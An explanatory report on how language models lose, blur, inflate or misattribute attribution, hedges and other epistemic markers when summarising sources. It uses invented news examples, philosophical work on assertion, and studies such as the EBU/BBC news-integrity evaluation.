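# How language models lose or distort attribution, hedges and other epistemic markers

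## What epistemic markers are and how a text can lose them

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows who holds a claim, on what evidence, or how firmly. Examples are "according to the police", "reportedly", "may" and "clearly". News reports, court judgments and encyclopedias depend on these markers because much of what they contain is second-hand. Without them, a reader may think the writer is vouching for a claim that somebody else made.

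People use language models to summarise documents, rewrite them and answer questions from them. In each case the model writes new sentences, and it may drop a marker that was in the source, weaken it, strengthen it or attach it to the wrong person.

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. People then compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model further to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely.

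### The four parts of a reported claim

Here is an invented news item about a paint factory.

> The regulator thinks the plant may have released solvent into the creek during the March flood. Lawyers for residents allege that managers knew solvent was escaping. The company denies both claims.

The item contains three claims, each with four parts. The claim holder is the person, body or document to which the writer attributes the claim. Strength is how firmly the holder states it. Scope is the conditions, population or setting for which the holder made it. The proposition is what remains, a statement that could be true or false.

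| Claim holder | Strength | Scope | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Tentative ("thinks", "may have") | The March flood | The plant released solvent into the creek |
| Lawyers for residents | Firm, though "allege" signals that proof is lacking | The March flood, by implication | Managers knew solvent was escaping |
| The company | Firm ("denies") | The March flood, by implication | Neither of these things happened |

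Only the first claim has all four parts written out. The other two rely on the opening sentence to mention the flood, so quoting the lawyers' sentence on its own loses that information.

Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, follow the linguist Kasper Boye in dividing epistemic meaning into evidence (where the information comes from, or what justifies it) and commitment (how certain the speaker is). Commitment is a continuous scale, on which they distinguish full, partial and neutral support. In their example, two people are looking for a lost book. If one of them thinks it "may be" under the sofa, the evidence so far leaves that possible; if it "has to be" there, the speaker has ruled out everywhere else. Evidence and commitment can vary independently, since a person can be more certain of something they know from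 hearsay than of something they half saw.

That scheme has no category for scope. Scope is logically part of the proposition and could stay there, but this report names it separately because a rewriter can widen it without changing the holder or any "may".

### The kinds of marker

Attribution is wording that assigns a claim to its holder. English mostly marks it with reporting verbs ("the regulator said") or with "according to". A citation is a link or reference to the document that is meant to support a sentence. A sentence can have a citation but no attribution, for example if it links to a news item but presents a lawyer's accusation as fact. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) distinguishes wording that mentions a definite source ("Wikipedia says") from wording that leaves the source unspecified ("they said").

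An attribution can include much more than a name. *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025), a scheme for labelling news sentences, has labels for the source, its credentials, the time and place of the statement and the person who received it. Other labels record whether the writer names the source and whether the words are a direct quotation or a paraphrase. A text can lose any of these details and still keep an attribution, as when "the regulator's chief chemist" becomes "an official". The scheme also distinguishes citing somebody as evidence for a fact from merely reporting that they spoke. For example, when a news story quotes Elon Musk, after a test flight, on his Starship rocket one day landing on Mars, the scheme classes the sentence as a report of his remark, because the journalist is not using his authority to support a verifiable fact.

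Attribution is also easy to remove. In English it can come after the claim, as in "The plant may have released solvent, the regulator said", and an editor who cuts the last three words still has a complete sentence.

Hedges lower the stated strength of a claim. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, gives "possible", "might" and "perhaps" as examples, and says writers use them to withhold full commitment, presenting a statement as an opinion that readers can dispute. Zhou and colleagues distinguish approximators from plausibility shields. Approximators such as "about" or "somewhat" make the content itself less exact ("about 400 litres"). Plausibility shields such as "I think" lower the speaker's commitment to the content without changing it, although not every linguist counts these as hedges. The regulator's "may have" also lowers commitment. So does "thinks" in the news item, which also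 identifies whose view is being reported. If a rewriter replaces "thinks" with "has established", the reader can still see who holds the view but not that they were unsure of it.

Boosters, by contrast, strengthen a claim. Hyland's examples are "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate", which writers use to express certainty and claim common ground with their readers. The boosted version of the regulator's claim is "The plant clearly released solvent." Writers can also hedge or boost without special words, by conveying their attitude through subordination, contrast or repetition. Hyland notes that choosing not to draw an obvious conclusion may itself carry meaning for expert readers. A summary that draws that conclusion changes the strength of the text even if it keeps every "may".

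Some reporting verbs convey the writer's judgment of whether the reported statement is true. Compare "lawyers claimed that managers knew" with "lawyers revealed that managers knew". Both attribute the statement to the lawyers, but the second normally commits the writer to it as well. "Reveal" is a factive verb, meaning that a writer who uses it presupposes (takes for granted) that the clause after it is true. "Claim" is non-factive and doesn't commit the writer either way. Kiparsky and Kiparsky's *Fact*, which introduced this distinction, classifies "allege", "assert" and "charge" as non-factive along with "claim".

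The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes a simple test for whether a sentence presupposes a claim, which is to check whether the sentence still suggests the claim when it is negated, turned into a question or prefixed with "maybe". "Lawyers did not reveal that managers knew" still suggests that managers knew, so "reveal" presupposes it. "Lawyers did not claim that managers knew" suggests nothing either way. "Demonstrate" asserts the truth of what follows without presupposing it. "Lawyers demonstrated that managers knew" commits the writer to the managers' knowledge, but "lawyers did not demonstrate that managers knew" leaves the question open.

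Presuppositions can also come from noun phrases. A definite description, such as "the leak", usually takes for granted that the thing it describes exists. A writer who uses the headline "Company denies managers knew of the leak" correctly reports the company's denial, but also presents the leak as fact, which is what the regulator alleges.

The invented news item has this problem too, because the lawyers allege that managers "knew" solvent was escaping, and "knew" is factive. Kiparsky and Kiparsky argue that presuppositions belong to the speaker, however deeply the factive clause is embedded. If that is right, the journalist who first wrote "may have" takes the escape of solvent for granted one sentence later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, says the inference is weaker under a verb such as "thinks", and a reader could similarly attribute this presupposition to the lawyers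 alone.

The border between factive and non-factive verbs is blurred. Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?*, list "know", "discover" and "reveal" as verbs that linguists standardly call factive, "say" and "suggest" as non-factive, and "acknowledge" as a verb that can go either way. They doubt that the line is sharp, and one awkward case they discuss is the remark that everyone knew stress caused ulcers, until two doctors proved that bacteria did. Here "knew" describes a confident false belief. So the choice of verb is strong evidence of what a writer takes to be true, but the surrounding sentences can outweigh it.

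Evidentials mark the kind of evidence behind a statement. English does this with ordinary words and phrases such as "reportedly" or "I heard". Many other languages do it grammatically, often with verb endings. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* classifies 418 languages. Of these, 71 have grammatical markers for both direct evidence (the speaker saw or heard the event) and indirect evidence (the speaker inferred it or learned of it from someone else), 166 have them only for indirect evidence, and 181 have none. In Lezgian, a language of the eastern Caucasus, the verb ending *-lda* turns "there will be a meeting today" into "they say that there will be a meeting today".

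Turkish has two past-tense endings, traditionally described as *-di* for what the speaker witnessed and *-miş* for what the speaker did not. These descriptions are approximate. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* that context and the speaker's stance also affect the choice of ending, and that *-miş* covers inference as well as hearsay. De Haan translates both *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* as "Ahmet came" and gives the difference only in a note beside the translation. A translator who wants to keep the distinction has to add a word such as "apparently". English grammar does not require that word, so readers cannot see that anything is missing when it is left out.

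De Haan distinguishes evidentials from markers of confidence, and the distinction is useful for English too. "Reportedly" marks information as second-hand. Many readers will infer doubt from it, but a writer can use it for something nobody disputes.

### Five ways to damage the news item

The rewrites below are also invented, in the style of a model's summary. Each damages one epistemic marker and leaves the sentences not shown unchanged. The first removes the mention of who holds a view.

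> The plant may have released solvent into the creek during the March flood.

This is attribution loss, in which the output states a claim without saying who held it in the source. Whether that is always an error is a separate question. The hedge is still there, but the doubt now belongs to the summary's writer, and a reader cannot tell that the suspicion came from a public body. Cutting the attribution from the next sentence would be worse, because the lawyers' claim contains no "may". Without "lawyers for residents allege that", it becomes "Managers knew solvent was escaping".

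In the second rewrite the claim still has a holder, but the wrong one.

> The regulator alleges that managers knew solvent was escaping.

Misattribution means assigning a claim, quotation or act to the wrong person, organization or document. Here, an accusation from one side of a dispute is attributed to the plant's regulator, so it carries the regulator's authority. The sentence reads well, and only someone with the original item could catch the mistake.

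The third removes a hedge.

> The regulator thinks the plant released solvent into the creek during the March flood.

The sentence still names the regulator as the holder and still marks the claim as a view with "thinks", but it turns a possibility into a conclusion. This type of certainty distortion is inflation, where the output states a claim more firmly than the source does. Deflation is the reverse, as when "the company denies both claims" becomes "the company has questioned both claims". Calibration, by contrast, is how well the certainty a speaker expresses matches how often that speaker is right. A summary can reproduce the regulator's "may have" faithfully even if the regulator's suspicions have often been wrong.

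The fourth widens the scope.

> The regulator thinks the plant may be releasing solvent into the creek.

The output keeps the holder and the hedge but omits the flood, and the change of tense turns one possible episode into a continuing practice. This kind of scope expansion happens whenever the output drops the conditions, population or setting that limited the source's claim. For example, it might report a finding about adults with one disease as a finding about adults in general.

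The last rewrite leaves out the denial, and this time the whole summary is on show.

> The regulator thinks the plant may have released solvent into the creek during the March flood. Lawyers for residents allege that managers knew solvent was escaping.

Both sentences match the original word for word, including every marker. Checking each sentence against the news item would reveal no errors, but the reader no longer learns that anyone disputes the account. Suppose instead that the three claims had come from three documents, and a summary concluded that the plant had polluted the creek with its managers' knowledge. That would be smoothing, which turns mixed or conditional evidence from several documents into one conclusion that is firmer or broader than they support.

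## Reporting a claim and endorsing it: when a missing marker is an error

Here is another invented news item, this time about bus lanes.

> The council opened bus lanes on Mill Road in March. The mayor said they had cut journey times by a fifth. The traders' association said the lanes had halved sales.

Suppose someone asks a model to summarise the item, and the summary includes the sentence "The bus lanes have halved sales on Mill Road." Most people would call this a mistake, and the argument for doing so has three steps.

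1. Readers take a plain declarative sentence as its writer's own claim.
2. The item supports only the claim that the traders' association said sales had halved.
3. So the summary claims more than the item supports.

The argument relies on the difference between describing a claim and endorsing it. "The association says sales have halved" describes a claim, while "Sales have halved" endorses it by presenting it as true. But writers often leave out markers without misleading anyone, as when an atlas gives the height of Everest without attributing it to surveyors, so the argument doesn't hold for every missing marker.

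### Does a plain sentence endorse what it states?

García-Carpintero writes in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that declarative sentences convey assertions unless something indicates otherwise. People judge assertions by whether they are true. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed an odd consequence, which is that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though it could easily be true. His explanation was that people who assert something imply that they believe or know it.

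We can therefore test a sentence in a summary by adding "but I don't believe it". "The association says the lanes halved sales, but I don't believe they did" makes sense, so its first half only reports the claim. "The lanes halved sales, but I don't believe they did" is absurd, so its first half endorses the claim. "The association discovered that the lanes halved sales, but I don't believe they did" is also absurd, because "discover" is a factive verb.

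Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it. They showed 12 models remarks such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether the speaker, Robin, made sense. In one version Robin made the remark sincerely. In another, a teacher had asked her to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, and the words about the gate were the line she read. The models accepted the remark far more often when Robin was reading aloud, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned in writing before answering and 40 when they did not. The classroom setting alone had much less effect. It raised acceptance of an ordinary coherent sentence by 6 points with written reasoning and 15 without. It changed acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin was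 not reading from the worksheet, by −4 points with reasoning and 10 without.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked the models what they would say in Robin's position, and separately what position a speaker must be in to say each sentence. The answers were inconsistent, since the models attributed the paradoxical sentence to speakers in positions where the models themselves would not have said it. Many of the models' reasoning traces also mentioned Moore by name. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. So a model that judges Robin correctly may still fail to apply the distinction when it writes a summary.

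### The silent "according to this article"

One objection to the first step is that the person who asked for a summary knows it is a summary, and may read every sentence as if it began "According to this article". People talk about fiction this way. Someone who says "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" isn't making a claim about the history of London. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed analysing such remarks with an operator, a phrase that changes what it takes for the rest of the sentence to be true. His operator is "in such-and-such fiction", which speakers can say or leave tacit. On one version of his analysis, "in the Holmes stories, A" is true if A is true in the possible worlds where someone tells the stories as known fact and which otherwise differ least from ours.

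García-Carpintero's example is the statement in Jane Austen's *Emma* that Emma Woodhouse had lived nearly twenty-one years. Nobody would criticise Austen for writing this about a person who never existed. But if a reader uses the same words to report the plot, the report is judged against the novel, so it is correct with "twenty-one" and would be incorrect with "fifty-one". By the same reasoning, a summary is judged against the article it summarises, and it can use plain sentences without endorsing any of them.

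Philosophers dispute whether the operator is part of the sentence or a way to describe how listeners interpret it. The bus-lane case doesn't depend on the answer, but it does depend on the operator's scope. If A stands for "according to the article", T for "according to the traders' association" and *p* for "the lanes have halved sales", then the item supports A(T(*p*)), meaning that the article says the association says *p*. With the silent operator restored, the summary means A(*p*), or that the article says *p*. A(T(*p*)) doesn't imply A(*p*), because a journalist can quote a claim while doubting it or knowing it to be false.

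If the silent operator applied to what quoted people say, any article that quoted two opponents would contradict itself. If the mayor had replied that sales rose, for example, the article would state both that sales halved and that they rose. Some texts really are inconsistent. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) mentions Dr Watson, whose single war wound is in his shoulder in one passage and his leg in another. Lewis prefers to accept each location as true in the stories without combining them. A news item that quotes two sides isn't inconsistent, so it doesn't need this solution.

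Another of Lewis's examples is closer to the news item. A singer plays an old stockman called Ugly Dave, who boasts that he is the best at everything. In the song, Dave is a liar, and he is the best only in his own boasts. A listener who reported that the song is about a brilliant stockman would have missed the point. Lewis admitted that he could not explain what keeps the song's story separate from Dave's boasts, since the singer is only pretending in both. In a news item the explanation is simple, because the words "the association said" separate the association's claim from the reporter's own. A summary that leaves those words out presents the association's claim as fact.

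The silent operator also depends on the reader knowing where a sentence came from. Lewis called sentences without the operator ambiguous abbreviations, according to García-Carpintero. In fiction, a name like "Sherlock Holmes" usually resolves the ambiguity, but "The bus lanes have halved sales" contains no such clue. If the user pastes it into a letter to the council, the recipient sees neither the article nor the request for a summary, and will read it as a claim about Mill Road. If a user instead asks "Have the bus lanes hurt trade?", the question is about Mill Road, so there is no request for a summary to supply the operator, even if the model takes its answer from the same article.

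### Whether models assert anything

Another objection to the first step is that a language model cannot make claims of its own, so nobody endorses anything when a marker goes missing. TsviBT takes this view in the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), arguing that no mind stands behind a model's sentence, and that nobody has staked a reputation on it or can explain what they meant by it.

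Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the main reasons for thinking that chatbots cannot assert. Assertion may require understanding one's words, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the listener thinks, or being answerable to norms. They describe an argument of the last kind by Butlin and Viebahn (2025), who hold that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. Sanctions require that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, and training on human ratings may give them the second. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, and losing credibility cannot be bad for something without interests. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that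 recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaint button. The thermometer also meets the first two conditions, but it seems implausible that it asserts anything.

Almotahari (2025) makes a different argument in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He says that people pass on knowledge by asserting things cooperatively, which involves a kind of respect for the listener's goals, and that anyone who shows this respect in a joint activity deserves it in return. We don't owe present-day models that respect, he argues, so they cannot be showing it to us and therefore cannot assert.

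Almotahari cites several authors who think that chatbots do make assertions. He quotes two of them, Freiman and Miller, who ask why an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion but the same announcement by a computer is not, given that passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Williams and Bayne add that chatbots can defend, explain and withdraw what they have said. People also complain when models present falsehoods as facts, but not when models write fiction, which suggests that we already treat some outputs as claims.

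Several positions lie in between. Nickel, whose view Williams and Bayne discuss, treats machines as proxies. If a father sends his young daughter to a shop to ask for flour, the request is his. Williams and Bayne object that a proxy normally speaks for an identifiable person. For the bus-lane summary, the user, the developer and the newspaper are all poor candidates. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the proxy account, arguing that we can make sense of conversations with chatbots only if we attribute the speech to the chatbots themselves. Williams and Bayne suggest a new category, proto-assertion, based on how the capacity to assert develops. Marsili proposes that model outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

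The bus-lane argument doesn't need to settle whether a model's output counts as an assertion, because its first step is about how readers take a sentence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, connects conversations with chatbots to make-believe. But even in make-believe, "sales have halved" and "traders say sales have halved" mean different things. Almotahari suggests that models might be like reliable clocks, from which people can learn the time without anyone telling them. A clock that runs an hour fast still misleads people. Likewise, a summary that reads "sales have halved" is faulty if its only basis is the traders' word, whether or not it is an assertion.

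If anything, attribution matters more on the view that models don't make assertions. If a model cannot vouch for the claim about sales, only the traders' association does, and a summary that omits the association leaves nobody vouching for it. TsviBT warns in an essay that unsourced claims then pass for consensus. In the essay's example, David judges Alice harshly because Bob and Carol have both spoken against her, but he doesn't know that both are relying on Eve, so he counts one witness as two.

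### When a reported claim is also an answer

The second step of the argument, that the item supports only the claim that the association spoke, is too strict as a general rule. The newspaper says in its own voice that the lanes opened in March, so the item supports that claim too. What people say is also often some evidence of what is true. Traders know what they sell, even if they also have a reason to exaggerate, so the item gives readers some reason to think that sales fell, but not enough to say flatly that they halved.

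Speakers often use reports to offer a claim without fully committing to it. In an example from Simons (2007), *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition*, someone asks who Louise was with last night, and the reply is "Henry thinks that she was with Bill." The main point of the reply is that Louise was with Bill. The speaker adds "Henry thinks" to give the source and to show that they aren't sure. If the question had been what was bothering Henry, a similar reply would have been about his state of mind. Two large experiments in *Evidential meaning of English clause-embedding verbs* fit this account. People found verbs such as "think" and "say" the most acceptable for giving this kind of hedged answer.

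Describing a claim and endorsing it are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose a user asks "Have the bus lanes hurt trade?" and the model replies "The traders' association says they have halved sales." The reply is accurate and keeps the attribution, but it still offers the claim as the answer, and the user may well conclude that trade has probably suffered. A more careful reply would add that the item gives no sales figures.

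Simons's analysis shows why it would be wrong to cut "Henry thinks" from "Henry thinks that she's left town", even if the main point is the claim about Louise. She argues that the speaker asserts only that Henry thinks Louise has left, and her evidence is how listeners can disagree. A listener who answers "But she hasn't" rejects the suggestion that Louise has left without contradicting the speaker, whereas "No he doesn't" does contradict the speaker. Without "Henry thinks", the speaker would be fully committed to Louise having left, and "But she hasn't" would contradict them too.

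The position of the attribution matters too. The linguist Koev contrasts "Jill said that the dean flirted with the secretary" with "The dean, Jill said, flirted with the secretary". On his analysis, the speaker of the second sentence asserts that the dean flirted, and "Jill said" adjusts the strength of that assertion. Journalists often use this form ("Sales have halved, the association said"). If Koev is right, such sentences come closer to endorsement than "The association said that sales have halved", even though both name the same source.

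### Facts that need no holder

The third step follows from the first two, but it counts against the summary only if a writer must never go beyond the source. Writers often know more than their source contains. If an article on coastal erosion quotes one scientist as saying that the Earth is warming, a writer who puts "The Earth is warming" in a summary claims more than that remark can support. This isn't an error, because there is overwhelming evidence from elsewhere.

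Here the attribution can itself mislead. "Scientists say the Earth is warming" suggests that the matter is open, and Simons's account of Henry and Louise explains why. A listener who hears a report of somebody's belief instead of a plain statement infers that the speaker lacked the evidence to make one. However, Koev's *Parentheticality, Assertion Strength, and Polarity* points out that people name sources for two opposite purposes, either to back up what they say or to reduce their responsibility for it. Readers can't tell from the words "Scientists say" alone which purpose they serve.

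Over-attribution means attributing a claim to someone when it needs no attribution. It often leads to false balance, which presents a settled matter as a dispute between equals ("Scientists say the Earth is warming, but others disagree"). A model could avoid attribution loss completely by attributing every sentence, but it would then over-attribute constantly.

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should not state opinions as facts or facts as opinions. They should state an uncontested fact without attribution, writing that the sky is blue rather than that some named author believes it is, and can cite a source so that readers can check. They should attribute an opinion to a named holder, and do the same for a factual claim on which reliable sources conflict. To prevent false balance, they should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

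The policy relies on editors being able to read widely and argue with one another about what is contested. A model that summarises one article has only that article and what it learned in training, unless it also searches for other sources. The bus-lane item, for instance, contains no information about whether anyone has measured sales on Mill Road.

### What people say and what is so

The problem is worse for language models because they first learn to predict what people wrote. "The lanes have halved sales" is a good prediction if people tend to write it in that context, whether or not sales have halved. This usually makes no difference, because people mostly write the truth about matters such as the boiling point of water, but it matters for popular myths and for press releases that many outlets repeat.

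Later training pushes models towards the truth. Williams and Bayne report Butlin and Viebahn's view that the output of a model trained only to predict text may have only the function of being statistically probable, but that suitable further training can give it the function of being true or informative. However, raters can reward only what looks true to them, and much of what the model draws on is still human writing.

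So when a model answers a question from memory without a hedge or attribution, its answer may reflect what is true or only what people commonly say. In the second case, the answer is really a report of what many unnamed writers have said, with the attribution missing. The user sees the same words either way. Many people can similarly state Fermat's Last Theorem without having followed the proof, but they can usually say that they learned it at school or read it somewhere. A model keeps no list of the documents that shaped its answer, so asking it where a claim came from may produce only another plausible sentence.

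The source of a claim can be ambiguous even when the prompt includes an article. If a summary of the erosion article says that the Earth is warming, the claim could come from the scientist in the article or from climate writing in the training data. A user needs to know the source to judge how much to rely on the claim.

### When dropping a marker is wrong

The objections leave the bus-lane argument standing in a narrower form, which gives a usable test. Read the output without the source or the user's request beside it. Leaving out the claim holder is an error if either of these conditions is met:

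- The available evidence would not justify a careful writer in stating the bare sentence on their own account. That evidence includes whatever the source reports in its own voice and is in a position to know, along with settled knowledge from elsewhere.
- The user asked who makes the claim, or needs to know this in order to judge it.

| The source | The output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper says the lanes opened in March | "The lanes opened in March" | Fine. This is a routine fact that the newspaper reports in its own voice. |
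| The traders' association says the lanes halved sales | "The lanes have halved sales" | Error. The claim depends on the word of an interested party. |
| The same | "Sales have halved", under the heading "What the traders say" | Fine. The heading attributes the claim. |
| A newspaper editorial calls the lanes a waste of money | "The lanes are a waste of money" | Error. This is an opinion, and the newspaper holds it. |
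| A scientist says the Earth is warming | "The Earth is warming" | Fine, unless the user asked what the scientist said. |

A hedge inside somebody's reported view needs a stricter rule, because evidence for a claim doesn't change what the person said about it. Suppose the mayor had said only that the lanes "may" have cut journey times, and the writer has timetable data showing that they did. The writer can now say "The lanes have cut journey times" without mentioning the mayor, but "The mayor says the lanes have cut journey times" would still be false. Similarly, the regulator in the solvent example only suspected a leak, and that would remain true even if someone later proved there was one.

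The first condition requires judging what is settled, and careful people will sometimes disagree about that. Someone who compares a summary with its source can therefore count how often the summary leaves out who holds a claim, but may need outside knowledge to decide which omissions are errors.

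## Reported claims that turn into plain statements

Attribution loss can be hard to notice. A summary can attribute a view to an unnamed source, or name the source once and then omit the attribution from later sentences. Here is another invented news item, about a charity.

> A former bookkeeper told the trustees that the treasurer had forged two signatures to pay herself £40,000 of donations. He said she had then deleted the emails about it. The treasurer says the money repaid a loan she had made to the charity.

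The simplest kind of loss is deletion.

> The treasurer forged two signatures to pay herself £40,000 of donations.

The bookkeeper has gone, and so has any sign that this is an accusation. Settled facts need no holder, but this claim does.

In a blurred attribution, the sentence still presents the claim as somebody's view but doesn't identify whose.

> The treasurer is believed to have forged two signatures to pay herself £40,000 of donations.

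English passive verbs make it easy to blur the source of a claim because they let a writer leave out who believes it. "There are concerns that" has the same effect. "Critics say" is a borderline case because it names a group but nobody a reader could find. Blurring can also imply something false. If only a bookkeeper has accused a treasurer, writing that the treasurer "is believed" to be guilty suggests that many people share the bookkeeper's view. It also hides the bookkeeper from readers, so they can't ask whether he had a grudge.

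An attribution can also lapse after the first sentence.

> A former bookkeeper told the trustees that the treasurer had forged two signatures to pay herself £40,000 of donations. She then deleted the emails about it.

The second sentence could be more of what the bookkeeper said or the writer's own statement. English has no verb form reserved for reported speech, so careful writers repeat "he said" every sentence or two, but a rewriter who wants a shorter text may cut the repeats. Bulleted summaries are especially likely to lose the attribution if it appears only in the opening sentence, because a reader can copy one bullet point without it. A heading that names the bookkeeper would avoid this, as "What the traders say" did for the bus lanes.

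Finally, an allegation can shrink to a noun phrase.

> The treasurer has answered the trustees' questions about the fraud.

"The fraud" presupposes what somebody only alleges, as "the leak" does in the headline about the paint factory. "The alleged fraud" would keep the marker with one extra word. "The payments" would also be fine, because both sides agree that the treasurer received the money.

### Opinions about TikTok that became facts

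Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, observed deletion and blurring in a task a reporter might give a model. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025 they used three tools to answer questions from these documents. Two, ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and Google's NotebookLM, retrieve relevant passages from a collection, and NotebookLM also cites them in its answers. They gave the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, all the documents at once.

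The researchers wrote five questions, which ranged in scope from the dominant arguments for banning TikTok to a point-by-point account of the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimony and page numbers. They ran each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100, and got 40 responses. One researcher then checked each sentence for hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the documents did not support.

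Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Half of the hallucinations were moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and another five were "alarming". In one of those five, ChatGPT described a TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

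Hagar and colleagues had planned to sort the hallucinations with an existing scheme that has categories for errors such as wrong numbers and dates, but almost all of them ended up under "miscellaneous". They found two patterns in that category. In the first, the tools described documents in ways the text didn't support, such as by saying that an article was "written for a general audience". The researchers called the second "attribution drift". The tools turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok, and turned concerns that a news article had quoted from a source into the model's own assertions. Some sentences used wording such as "is seen as" without saying who held that view.

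This is good evidence that attribution loss happens in ordinary use, but not of how often it happens. Hagar and colleagues give no separate rate for attribution drift, so the 30% includes every other kind of hallucination. They studied one topic, and a political dispute full of accusations probably gives a model more attributions to lose than most subjects. There was only one annotator, so it is unclear whether a second would have marked the same sentences. That matters more for attribution than for wrong dates, because deciding whether a missing attribution is an error takes judgment.

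The wording of the questions makes that judgment harder. If a user asks for "the most dominant arguments for banning TikTok", the request arguably marks each item in the answer as somebody's argument. But when the user asks for "specific testimonies", as in the narrowest question, leaving out the witness is plainly a failure. The researchers don't say how much of the drift came from each question.

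The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of responses. According to its methods section, ChatGPT produced 10 and Gemini 15. The results section gives the reverse, with 4 faulty responses out of 10 for Gemini and 6 out of 15 for ChatGPT. Other figures in the paper fit the methods section better. Faulty responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. If Gemini had six faulty responses, ChatGPT four and NotebookLM two, the total is 6 × 4 + 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 36 hallucinations. The five alarming ones are then 14% of the total, matching the paper's percentage. With the results section's numbers, the total is 31 and the share is 16%. The headline rates are the same in both cases.

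Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM did better because it has to cite its sources. They may be right, but they acknowledge that the tools differ in their underlying models and in how they handle documents, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The samples are also small. NotebookLM gave 2 faulty responses out of 15, and the other two tools together gave 10 out of 25. If all three were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would do at least this well by chance about 7% of the time. Attribution drift also appeared both in the tools that retrieve passages and in the one that reads everything at once. A citation after "TikTok is dangerous" lets readers find the hearing, but they can't tell from the sentence that the claim is one senator's opinion.

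### The EBU and BBC study

A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), did measure something close to attribution loss. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it, and the BBC led it. In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

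The journalists then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context and editorialisation (adding value judgments that the source did not contain). For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues, which were those that could materially mislead the user. The organisers excluded refusals and unevaluated answers, which left 2,709 answers.

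| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the criteria | 45% | 26% and 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% and 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% and 24% |
| Accuracy of quotations, in the 1,053 answers that had any | 12% | 2% and 25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% and 17% |
| Editorialisation, in the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content | 6% | 2% and 15% |

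Sourcing problems, such as missing links or links to pages that don't support the claim, account for much of the 45% that made the headlines. The figure most relevant to attribution loss is the 6% of answers, roughly 160, that presented opinion as fact. The rates for the four assistants were similar, between 6% and 8%.

In some cases, the model simply drops the attribution. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated that "Membership in the alliance provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, from an interview that Copilot used as its source. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's account, which several economists had rejected, so omitting the attribution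 also hid the dispute.

Other answers leave it partly unclear who holds a view. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini put the words "slave law" in quotation marks without saying who had used them. When Radio France asked about a gesture that Elon Musk made at a rally in 2025, Gemini reported that a Wikipedia page "states" whom the gesture was meant to appeal to. But the page attributed that view to "some media outlets" and cited a newspaper article behind a paywall, so even a reader who checked the sources would have struggled to find out whose view it was. Gemini turned a claim that Wikipedia reported into one that Wikipedia made, which is the same mistake as treating the traders' claim about bus lanes as the newspaper's.

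The 6% is hard to interpret as a rate of attribution loss. It is probably too low as a measure of how models handle opinions, because it is a share of all answers, including those that contain few opinions. Two of the 30 questions, for example, were where Musk is from and how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU lists Orbán and whether climate change is getting better among the topics that need a clear separation of fact from opinion. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 40% of the answers about Orbán and 38% of those about climate change, though these percentages also include errors unrelated to attribution.

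On the other hand, the 6% includes opinions that an assistant attributed to the wrong person or organization. For example, Gemini's answer about Orbán counted SVT among his critics, when SVT had only reported the criticism. The published figure doesn't separate such misattribution from attribution loss.

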